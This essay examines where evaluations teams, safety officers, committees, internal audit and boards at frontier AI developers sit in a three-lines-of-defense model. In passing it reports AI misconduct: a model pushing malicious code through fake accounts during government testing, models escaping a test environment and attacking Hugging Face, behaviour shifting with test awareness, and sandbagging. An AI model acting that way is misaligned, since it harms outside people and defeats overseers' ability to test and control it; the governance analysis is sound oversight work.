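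Outsiders played a larger role in a separate incident. While AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that nobody was harmed.

Two investigations appeared on October 23. Anthropic's Alignment team wrote *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines what the model's actions reveal about its alignment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues wrote *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, and they found similar behavior in other companies' models. AISI (2026) describes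 Anthropic's analysis as independent of its own.

Each investigator had some reason to emphasize the other's part in the incident, because Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. AISI addressed this partly by reporting separately on its own testing arrangements, which it has since changed. Publishing both investigations on the same day also let readers compare them before either became the accepted version.

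They agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. Anthropic had met the same difficulty in September, when it recreated the earlier Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic was cautious about applying this result to the real world because the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

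How much risk remains in the newer models depends on which explanation is correct. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but it may not if it came from awareness. The staff who designed the training know the most about it, but they have the most to gain if training gets the credit, so the head of research should get the answer from someone else before relying on the lower figure.

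## Why evaluations teams are hard to place

An evaluations team is hard to place because it can measure a model very well and still be unable to challenge anyone. This may happen when the research group asks for the tests, supplies the model and the computing power, and uses the scores to plan its next training run. The team still looks easier to place than an alignment team, and seems to belong in the second line, because it measures the model and mostly leaves it unchanged.

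### One test from start to finish

A hypothetical company wants to know whether its new model could help someone with basic scientific training do dangerous work in a biology lab. Several people make choices after the company asks this question and before it decides whether to launch the model.

The evaluators first choose a test. They can't safely measure the real danger, so they use a stand-in, such as 500 questions about fixing failed experiments with harmless microbes. The stand-in must require the same skills as the dangerous work. A quiz on textbook knowledge wouldn't test much of what makes lab work hard.

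The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. Evaluators can let the model search the literature, give it more time to reason, write better prompts or train it further on similar problems. They also need a version with few safeguards, because refusals can make a model appear much less capable than it is.

Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, evaluators should at least match the elicitation skill of people who might misuse the model and the tools customers will have. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability, since better methods may appear later.

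Then the evaluators score the answers, which requires deciding whether a partly correct answer counts and whether a refusal is a failure. Bugs, such as a search tool crashing halfway through a question, can also make a capable model look weak.

Comparing the score with a threshold takes judgment. OpenAI says some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has, so it also considers other evidence, such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations, and makes a "holistic judgment". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may update the alert threshold. That can be sensible, but the people who want to launch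 the model shouldn't make the change alone.

Finally, someone recommends what to do and someone decides. Evaluators may just report the score or also advise on the launch. Whoever decides accepts the remaining risk, which is first-line work. According to the policy extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI assigns this decision to the chief executive or a designee.

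By then, the person deciding may see only a score of 62 against a threshold of 70. The score doesn't show the choices made about tools, prompts and refusals, and only someone who reads the underlying records can question them.

### One score, several uses

The same score can guide developers, give a reviewer grounds to object and serve as evidence for the board.

OpenAI used evaluations as a development tool in 2026, after giving some staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

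A few weeks later, test results slowed the developers down. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, concerns Astra, then an unreleased model. Based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the more serious of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. It then required its strictest security for work with Astra and monitored all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The two reasons were the Astra finding and an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

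Directors should see the evaluators' own wording of such a finding, because a summary can change its meaning. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that Astra "may meet" the critical threshold, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had determined that the model presented a critical risk. A summary can also understate a finding by turning "we can't rule it out" into "we found no proof".

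Since the same score has all these uses, the line depends on who controls the test and its result:

| | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned the test? | Research or product | An executive who runs neither | Internal audit or the board |
| Who can order a rerun? | The risk owner | That executive, even if the owner objects | Internal audit or the board |
| Who receives the result? | The developers | That executive, as well as the owner | The board, without management's edits |

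If the answers for one test fall in different columns, the power to order a rerun seems the most important. If the chief risk officer can order a rerun of a test that research commissioned, the first score is open to challenge. If only the head of research can order one, a reviewer who suspects weak elicitation can complain but can't find out whether the complaint is right. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, can request further evaluation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's guidance, so it could presumably turn the request down.

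An evaluations team does first-line work when it gives a model hacking tools and a target, no matter who commissions the test, because running the test is itself risky. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment before they attacked Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The head of evaluations should own the risk of such an escape, and someone outside the team should check that models can't get out of the test environment.

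### What research controls

An evaluations team can have its own executive and still depend on research for almost everything it uses.

The Code requires signatories to give evaluators enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns. Reruns are probably the easiest to cut when processors are scarce, because executives already have a score from the first run. A separate computing budget would help, provided the head of research can't borrow from it.

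Evaluators also depend on other teams when they share equipment. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI moved its research work into more secure environments. On August 18, some training and evaluations of Astra met the new requirements, but many workloads were still on hold. OpenAI chose to move safety and alignment work first. That was a good choice, but evaluators who use the same machines as researchers depend on whoever decides which work moves first.

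Research also decides which version of the model the evaluators receive. The Code calls for evaluators to have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning and internal activity. It also calls for them to get relevant information about training data and past results. If research keeps training the model after handing over a copy, the evaluation results may not apply to the released model.

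Launch deadlines can also leave evaluators too little time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for a full assessment with most risks and testing methods, though the lighter tests that companies run during development can be quicker. If the research team delivers the final version two weeks before a fixed launch date, the evaluators have only 10 business days. The company should count this period from the day the evaluators receive the model, and move the launch if the research team delivers late.

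Critics suspect that commercial pressure already affects testing. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, an April 2025 news story, reports accusations that OpenAI had lowered its safety standards to release models faster and had been late with its safety testing reports. These accusations are too general to show that OpenAI cut a particular test short. A company can make such a claim easier to check by recording when evaluators received each version, when they finished, and which planned tests they dropped.

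Fortune (2025) also reports criticism of OpenAI's statement that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, but that confirmation should not come from an executive who wants to launch.

Faster tests can relieve some of the pressure. OpenAI says it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and it has built automated evaluations to keep up. But an automated test can run for a year without anyone noticing that it measures the wrong things.

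The last dependency comes from feeding results back into training. The Code lists keeping test data out of training as one sign of a valid evaluation, because a model's score on questions it has already seen is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. A less obvious problem arises when the same failures shape both the fix and the next test, as they did with OpenAI's long-running model. A good score on the new test would show that the model had improved on the failures OpenAI knew about, but would be weaker evidence about other failures. If the evaluators suggested the fix, they would also be judging their own idea.

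### The case for staying close

Good elicitation takes many of the same skills as building a product, such as writing prompts, connecting tools and training the model further to get the best performance from it. The people who trained the model often know best how to do this. An independent team with less skill may get a lower score, and the company may then release a dangerous model as a result.

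Closeness also gives evaluators earlier access to models. If they can test a model halfway through training, the company has months to prepare safeguards, rather than the weeks it may have if they first see the finished model.

Much of the best evidence on whether a model is dangerously good at speeding up AI research comes from the research group itself. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing risk. It doesn't expect this for AI research, because few others work as hard at that as it does. It may therefore look at its own rate of progress to judge this risk. An evaluator in another department would have to ask the researchers how much the model helps them.

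These are good reasons for evaluators to work with researchers, but they don't require a shared boss. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early versions of models and versions with fewer safeguards. If outsiders can get that access, so can evaluators in another department. Researchers' help is harder to arrange, because a busy researcher will usually help close colleagues first. The company could lend the evaluators two or three researchers for each major test and have the head of evaluations direct their work.

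Closeness can also draw evaluators into product development. Suppose they build a search tool that makes the model much better at biology questions, and the product team adopts it. Doing this once is harmless, but a team that regularly supplies such tools is helping to develop the product, and its executive may then have trouble complying with the separation rule.

Companies appear to pay more attention to oversight than to elicitation. METR compared 12 companies' safety policies in December 2025 and found that all 12 addressed accountability, but only seven addressed elicitation. A committee can review a score carefully and still be misled if nobody has specified how hard the testers had to try to draw out the model's capabilities.

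### How banks separate testing from validation

Banks have long divided similar work, because an error in their statistical models can cost them a lot of money. In 2011, US regulators issued joint guidance on this risk. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published it as OCC (2011).

Under that guidance, developers test their own model first. They check its accuracy, try a wide range of inputs and look for conditions in which it performs poorly. Other people then validate it by checking whether it works as expected and where its limits are. Validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model, and no stake in whether it passes.

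The guidance also recognizes that developers and users may be the best people to do some of the validation, but an independent party then has to review their work critically and do some additional checking. This suits AI companies with few experts, because the research group's best people can carry out the elicitation while a reviewer from another department reads the records and repeats part of the test.

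The guidance also warns that people who use a bank's model are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The same applies to product teams. A head of product will probably object when a test makes a model look too dangerous to launch, but may accept a suspiciously low score.

The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance puts less weight on structure but still mentions possible conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. It also describes internal audit's usual role as judging whether the bank manages model risk rigorously, without repeating the validation. Auditors at an AI developer could likewise check how the company tests its models without running the biology tests themselves.

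The 2026 guidance is less strict in other ways. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation is complete, while paying more attention to the model's limitations and applying controls such as closer monitoring. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. An AI developer can still borrow the stricter separation in the 2011 guidance, but shouldn't describe it as what US regulators now expect of banks.

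### Where the comparison fails

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, but even without that exclusion, the comparison would have limits.

Bank validators can compare a model's predictions with what happened. If the model expected 2% of borrowers to default and 5% did, something is wrong. Evaluators can't make this comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they can't learn from experience whether 70 was the right threshold.

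Validators also start with a description of what the model is supposed to do, while evaluators look for abilities that the developers may not have intended or noticed. Good documentation helps a reviewer less with these abilities, since the developers may not have known to include them.

Unlike a loan model, an advanced AI model might recognize a test and change its behavior. The Code requires evaluators to minimize the risk of deception during tests, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A reviewer may therefore need to check whether the model underperformed on purpose, as well as whether the testers made a real effort.

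Banks and AI companies also differ in who bears the harm from their models. The 2011 guidance points out that the bank as a whole ultimately bears the risk from its models, so its executives have a selfish reason to want honest validation. If an AI model helps someone spread a disease, most of the victims will have no connection to the developer. This makes the case for separate reviewers stronger at an AI company than at a bank.

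It also makes early use more dangerous. A bank can limit its losses by trying an unvalidated loan model on a few customers, but a model that can attack other companies' systems may do serious harm even when only a few employees have access to it.

### A score of 62 and a rerun

The hypothetical company sets its threshold at 70% correct answers. It treats a model as having reached the threshold unless the evidence rules that out, and such a model needs extra safeguards before launch. The evaluators work for the head of research, and a reviewer with a biology background works for the chief risk officer.

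On the first run, the model answers 310 of the 500 questions correctly, a score of 62. The evaluators calculate the margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.043, or about 4 percentage points

This gives a 95% range of roughly 58 to 66, which looks safely below 70. However, the calculation accounts only for chance in which questions the test included. It doesn't account for weak elicitation, so even a narrow range can be too low.

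The reviewer reads the records and finds that the model refused 40 questions, which the evaluators counted as failures. The model also had no search tool, although customers will have one. The reviewer orders a rerun using a version of the model that has a search tool and fewer safeguards.

The head of research objects that stronger elicitation can always raise a score. This is a fair point, because a reviewer who kept demanding reruns until the score passed 70 would make the threshold meaningless. But this reviewer asks only that testers meet the standard the company had already written down, which requires them to use the tools customers will have and to remove refusals that a determined user could get around.

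On the rerun, the model answers 365 questions correctly, a score of 73. Of the 55 additional correct answers, 30 are to questions it had refused and 25 come from using the search tool. The new range is roughly 69 to 77, so the head of research can still argue that the model's true score is just under 70. Under the company's rule, that argument isn't enough to treat the model as below the threshold. OpenAI reports that it has likewise treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

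The table compares what happened with what would probably have happened if one team had held every role.

| Step | Separate roles | One team in every role |
|---|---|---|
| First run | First line: evaluators report 62 to the head of research | The team reports 62 |
| Review | Second line: the reviewer reads the records and orders a rerun | Nobody else reads the records |
| Decision | First line: the head of research delays the launch to add safeguards | The team approves the launch without extra safeguards |
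| Assurance | Third line: internal audit checks whether the rerun met the written standard and whether earlier tests had the same flaw | The team tells the board that its testing works |
| Board's information | Both scores and the reasons for the difference | "Below the threshold" |

The single team wouldn't have to be dishonest, since it did get a score of 62 and its arithmetic was correct. Careful evaluators might have noticed the refusals and repeated the test. But the board couldn't tell a careful team from a careless one, since both could report a score below the threshold.

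The evaluators in this example stayed in the research department. This worked because someone outside the department had the records, the skill to understand them and the power to order a rerun. A small company can do the same, but may have to hire a reviewer from outside the company.

A company with more evaluators should probably leave the quick development tests in research and move the full pre-launch assessment to the chief risk officer. This would reduce the influence of research deadlines on the assessment, but someone outside the chief risk officer's staff would then have to challenge the staff's elicitation methods.

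Outside evaluators could do it, and the Code normally requires signatories to use them in addition to internal evaluators. It makes exceptions for models that are similar to, or safer than, one already found acceptable, and for companies that search early but can't find anyone qualified. It also bars signatories from undermining outside tests by storing or analyzing the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission, which helps keep the questions out of the next training run.

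### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind place their evaluators

The three companies publish more about their tests than about whom the testers work for.

In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting. The team was to report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group and recommend changes. The later *Preparedness Framework* has the group recommend safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject them. Evaluations that inform this advice look like second-line work.

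Other OpenAI teams produce evidence about risk. OpenAI (2025) describes platform safety teams that monitor how models behave after release and pass what they learn to other safety teams. OpenAI's May 2026 framework lists a separate Head of Preparedness and Head of Safety Systems, but the listing doesn't show whom either reports to or who sets their budgets. The current arrangement is in dispute. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had split the Preparedness team's work among existing teams, but OpenAI denied disbanding the team.

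At Anthropic, the Alignment team's work includes both training and evaluation, so at least some evaluators seem to be on the same team as people who train models. This doesn't establish the reporting line for the people who test for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by METR, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary safeguards when the required ones weren't ready. That doesn't show who controlled the tests behind those decisions.

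Google DeepMind describes its tests in detail without naming the team that runs them. Under its framework, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before an external launch. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member at the research organization GovAI, welcomes several of the framework's changes but calls its governance section thin. According to the commentary, the section doesn't identify who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a launch or what happens when internal teams disagree. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether anyone at Google DeepMind could insist on rerunning a test against the developers' wishes.

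## Placing safety officers, review committees, internal audit and the board

As with teams, the line a safety officer or committee belongs to depends on what they do, not on their title, which often suggests oversight. It depends mainly on whether they accept a risk or advise the person who does. The board belongs to none of the three lines.

| Role | Who holds it | Power | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
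| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | One member of staff | Approves plans together with the chief executive; oversees the safety policy | First line when approving, second when overseeing |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Staff appointed by the chief executive or a designee | Recommends safeguards and whether to release | Second line |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils (2025) | Senior managers | Approve plans for risky models; review how the framework works | First line when approving, second when reviewing |
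| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Governing body |
| Anthropic's board | Directors, most of them chosen by an independent trust | Approves safety reports in one special case; otherwise hears of decisions afterward | Governing body |

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. It has kept the post in every version since. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer does first-line work by approving decisions to develop or deploy a model, and second-line work by checking major contracts against the policy, overseeing how the company carries it out, and handling reports of violations.

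Both kinds of work go into the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report, and others at the company look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans. The officer therefore judges the evidence and accepts the remaining risk in a single decision.

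Anthropic sets no rule in these procedures for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If a plan needs approval from both, the officer has a veto and shares ownership of the risk. If the chief executive can go ahead alone, the officer is only an adviser. A company that copies this arrangement should state in writing whether both must approve.

In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. The current policy doesn't name the post's holder or that person's manager, so anyone mapping Anthropic should confirm both. If Kaplan still has both jobs and the science job includes running research, he helps create the risks and also oversees the policy meant to limit them. The IIA's model allows that, but it would conflict with the Code's separation rule if Anthropic also named him as its monitoring executive.

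Choosing someone so senior has advantages. A co-founder can refuse a chief executive more easily than a newly hired compliance manager can, and a scientist can tell when a test is weak. A company can keep most of these advantages by having the senior scientist sign as an owner and giving the monitoring to an executive outside research.

Anthropic has reduced the conflict in one respect. Staff who think someone has broken the policy can choose who receives their report, and the choices include an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient is a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on these reports, including those the company could not substantiate.

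### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

That makes the group a fairly clear case of the second line, because a launch can go ahead even if its members say nothing.

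The group's one decision-making power is the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This can matter more than a recommendation about safeguards, because a model outside the framework skips the whole review. It is still second-line work, much like a compliance officer's ruling on whether a policy applies.

The group is less independent than its duties suggest. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them, so a member who has objected to launches may hesitate to object again. OpenAI also asks the group to recommend steps that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible advice, but a manager who wants to launch quickly could cite it against recommendations that would cause delay.

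However, OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This makes it harder to ignore the group quietly. A company that wants a stronger group could require board approval to appoint the chair or remove a member early.

OpenAI says less about individual responsibility in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The section on allocating responsibility mostly names companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The section refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployments.

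Of the Code's four responsibilities, the section covers only oversight. It names no executive who owns the risk, no executive who monitors it and no head of internal audit. The Preparedness Framework makes the chief executive the risk owner. The Safety Advisory Group comes closest to providing support and monitoring, but the Code's detailed terms call for an executive. The published document is a summary, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may fill these gaps.

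A subsidiary's directors usually can't dismiss the parent company's chief executive, and they depend on the parent for information about its models. The Irish board can therefore oversee risk only if someone at the parent company in California has a duty to send it the test results and answer its questions.

Some positions in the framework may already have changed. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president. Whoever runs both can own risk but shouldn't also be the executive who monitors it.

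### When a safety committee is made up of research heads

Suppose a company has a Model Safety Committee whose members are the heads of pretraining, post-training, product and alignment. A majority must approve each model before it launches. The members read every test result, argue for hours and reject about a third of launch requests.

The committee is still in the first line because its members run the activities that create the risk, and they accept that risk when they vote to approve a launch. Rejecting many requests shows that they are careful risk owners. Similarly, if a group of loan managers turned down a third of the largest loans, a bank would still want credit-risk specialists to question the loans they approved.

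A committee like this has weaknesses that an outside reviewer would not share. Each member will need the others' votes for their own project in a few months, which gives them a reason to be lenient. And if the vote is three to one and the launch goes badly, each member can blame the others. The company can address this diffusion of blame by having the head of research sign the decision, with the committee as advisers.

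It seems better for the chief risk officer to attend, speak and send a separate opinion to whoever signs than to become a fifth voter. Giving the officer a vote to bring in more challenge would mostly make the officer less able to challenge the decision. An officer who votes for a launch has a reason to defend it later, and one who votes against it and loses has still taken part in the decision.

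Google DeepMind's councils have had a similar mix of duties. Under its February 2025 framework, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council would approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the framework was working. Approving a response is first-line work and reviewing the framework is second-line work, so that council could be reviewing its own approvals.

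In April 2025, Google DeepMind said Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. The company's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chaired the other council. Because senior managers led both councils, neither could be in the third line. The company's 2026 framework doesn't name the body that accepts the remaining risk before a launch, so the 2025 arrangement may no longer apply.

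### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's nonprofit parent controls the company that builds and sells its models. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), from OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, specifies that the Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the nonprofit's board. A contract gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security, and the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

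The committee's chair must not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee's work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The committee then had four members. According to SecurityWeek, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left it in 2024, and the three members besides Kolter also sat on the OpenAI board.

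Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law quoted in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did. But she worries that many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, because, she says, it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Under the memorandum, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has tracked the restructuring, considers this the most important concession that the state attorneys general won. But the rule applies to directors, who still depend on managers for most of what they know about a model.

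The committee is part of the governing body. When it orders more safeguards, it is overseeing the chief executive, who still owns the risk of whatever OpenAI releases. If it approved every release itself, those decisions would be reserved for the board, and the committee couldn't treat its own approval as assurance that they were sound.

Outsiders can't tell how often the committee has used its powers. Kolter told the Associated Press that it can delay a release until the company adds safeguards, but declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. An unused power might still influence managers, or they might have stopped thinking about it. Internal auditors could check how often the committee asked for changes and what the company did next, without publishing anything.

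The committee gained expertise in September 2026 when Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training on human feedback, joined it. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with his research background can ask why an alignment test should be trusted, but a part-time director can't repeat the test and needs someone inside the company who can examine the records.

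Directors also need staff who are willing to bring them bad news. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they addressed all three bodies as responsible for overseeing safety and reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. The Safety Advisory Group answers to the chief executive, so it can't independently judge a complaint about management. A mapping should specify which concerns staff should take to a management group and which they should take straight to the board.

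### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Stokel-Walker reports that the trust can choose four of the seven directors, and Anthropic says the trust's appointees first became a majority in April.

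This makes the board more independent of management than most boards, but not fully independent, because the chief executive is a director and the company's president chairs the board. A head of internal audit at the company should report to a committee that includes neither of them.

The filing also describes a board committee on safety and risk, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). For most Risk Reports, though, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and the board and the trust learn of it afterwards. The board and the trust must approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add relatively little to the risks other companies' models already pose.

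Requiring the board's approval there makes sense, because a company under pressure can almost always point to a rival. But boards usually act after a release, when directors can have the company withdraw a model but can't undo an attack that someone planned with it during its first week. A board that wants to act earlier should list the kinds of release that must come to it first, such as any model that has reached a new level of danger.

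Boards also need to make sure the company can withstand a delayed launch. Sharma, a specialist in AI standards, suggests that before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer should work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer commitments and pay. The board should also specify who can pause a release and who can override the pause, and anyone who overrides it should record the reasons before the release. Without these arrangements, an overseer who is right about a model may still be overruled because the company has already promised it to customers.

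### Is the board the third line?

Anthropic has described its board, supported by the trust and outside partners, as its third line of defense. In the IIA's model, internal audit is the third line, and the board receives assurance.

The difference matters in practice. When Anthropic made that comparison, two of its four directors were executives and another was an investor, so critics objected that the board wasn't independent. The trust's majority on the board has largely resolved that objection. But even a fully independent board meets only occasionally and works mostly from papers that managers write. Without auditors, it can only check management's account of a launch against other accounts from management.

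Anthropic's policy includes two checks that resemble an audit. The company regularly reviews how it carries out the policy, and about once a year it pays an outside organization to assess whether it followed the main procedures. The outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

The company's experience shows how much that limit could matter. Looking back on the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer. It judged that neither fault had made its models much less safe. A procedural review would easily catch the missed deadline, but it might not catch the weak elicitation unless the procedure specified those methods. Of the two faults, weak elicitation is more likely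 to hide a dangerous ability.

### Why a testing team can't simply become internal audit

A company that has good evaluators or stress-testers but no auditors may be tempted to rename the testers "Internal Audit." A new name alone doesn't change their manager or pay arrangements. If that manager also runs a department they audit, they are not independent of it.

They would also be judging their own work. A team like Anthropic's stress-testers reviews safety reports and suggests improvements, so it has helped shape the reports an auditor would examine. Under the audit profession's standards, auditors' objectivity is presumed impaired if they assess an activity they were responsible for within the past 12 months. A company that releases a model every few months might launch several before the renamed team could properly audit its safety reporting.

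Testers and auditors also examine different things. Testers check whether a model can help with an attack or whether a filter fails, while auditors check whether anyone acted on the results. Auditors might compare the test report with the version the board saw, check that the person who accepted the risk had the authority to do so, and look for cases in which the chief risk officer objected and then gave way without a recorded reason. A team could be excellent at breaking models but not think to check records such as meeting minutes.

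Renaming the team also leaves a gap in the second line. Auditors take no part in management's decisions, so the eight people would have to stop advising on releases and someone else would have to take over that work.

A real change takes longer because the board has to hire a chief audit executive and set the internal audit unit's budget. One or two testers can move to the unit if they don't audit projects they recently worked on, while the rest remain in the second line. The chief audit executive doesn't need to be an AI researcher, but has to know when to bring one in.

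### Designing internal audit for a frontier developer

Companies rarely describe these roles in what they publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on their published material. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%. Some companies may have auditors they don't describe publicly.

In a paper published the same month, Gomez and colleagues break the design of an internal audit function for frontier AI into scope, sourcing, frequency and access. They conclude that such a function could complement outside evaluations and give boards and regulators more confidence in the whole system of controls.

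An internal audit can cover the model, the system around it and the company's governance. For a cyberattack risk, an auditor could examine how often the model refuses harmful requests, whether monitoring staff follow up on alerts, or whether the right executive accepted the remaining risk. A new audit unit should probably start with governance, because outside testers already examine models but almost nobody independent examines how the company makes decisions. Governance audits are also relatively inexpensive, since a few auditors can learn a great deal from the records of the last three launches.

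Staffing internal audit is mostly a trade-off between familiarity with the company and technical expertise. In-house auditors know whom to ask and notice when a written procedure isn't followed, but few of them can judge an alignment test. Outside specialists can, but they leave when the contract ends. Co-sourcing, which combines the two, seems best for most frontier developers. A permanent chief audit executive would hire specialists for particular audits, then check that managers have fixed the problems the specialists found.

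Some of those specialists are already working inside the companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover a secure on-site workplace, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and ways to settle disputes. These assessments are external assurance and don't replace an internal unit that chooses what to examine next and follows up between assessments.

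Governance changes slowly, so a yearly audit suits it. But some events should trigger a shorter audit immediately, such as a serious incident, a model that reaches a new level of danger, or an executive's decision to override the chief risk officer. Auditors shouldn't sign off on individual launches, because that would make them part of the decision.

They can sample past launches instead. Suppose a company makes 12 release decisions in a year, three of them with a serious flaw in the process, and the auditors pick four at random:

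1 − (9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10 × 6/9) ≈ 0.75

If auditors randomly sample four of a year's 12 launch decisions and three of the 12 were flawed, they have about a 75% chance of finding at least one flawed decision. If only one was flawed, the chance falls to one in three. Random sampling is therefore better at revealing a repeated problem than a single disastrous exception, so auditors should always add the year's riskiest launch to the sample.

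Deciding what auditors can see is the most sensitive choice, because each additional person who can see a company's secrets could leak them. Auditors rarely need a copy of the model's weights. They need test records, early drafts of risk reports, access logs and minutes, and they can read the most sensitive of these in a secure room without taking copies. A company should have a strong reason for refusing even this, given that Anthropic shares its final Risk Reports, without redactions, with at least 200 employees. Whenever a manager denies the auditors a record, the chief audit executive should tell the board and pass on the manager's reason.

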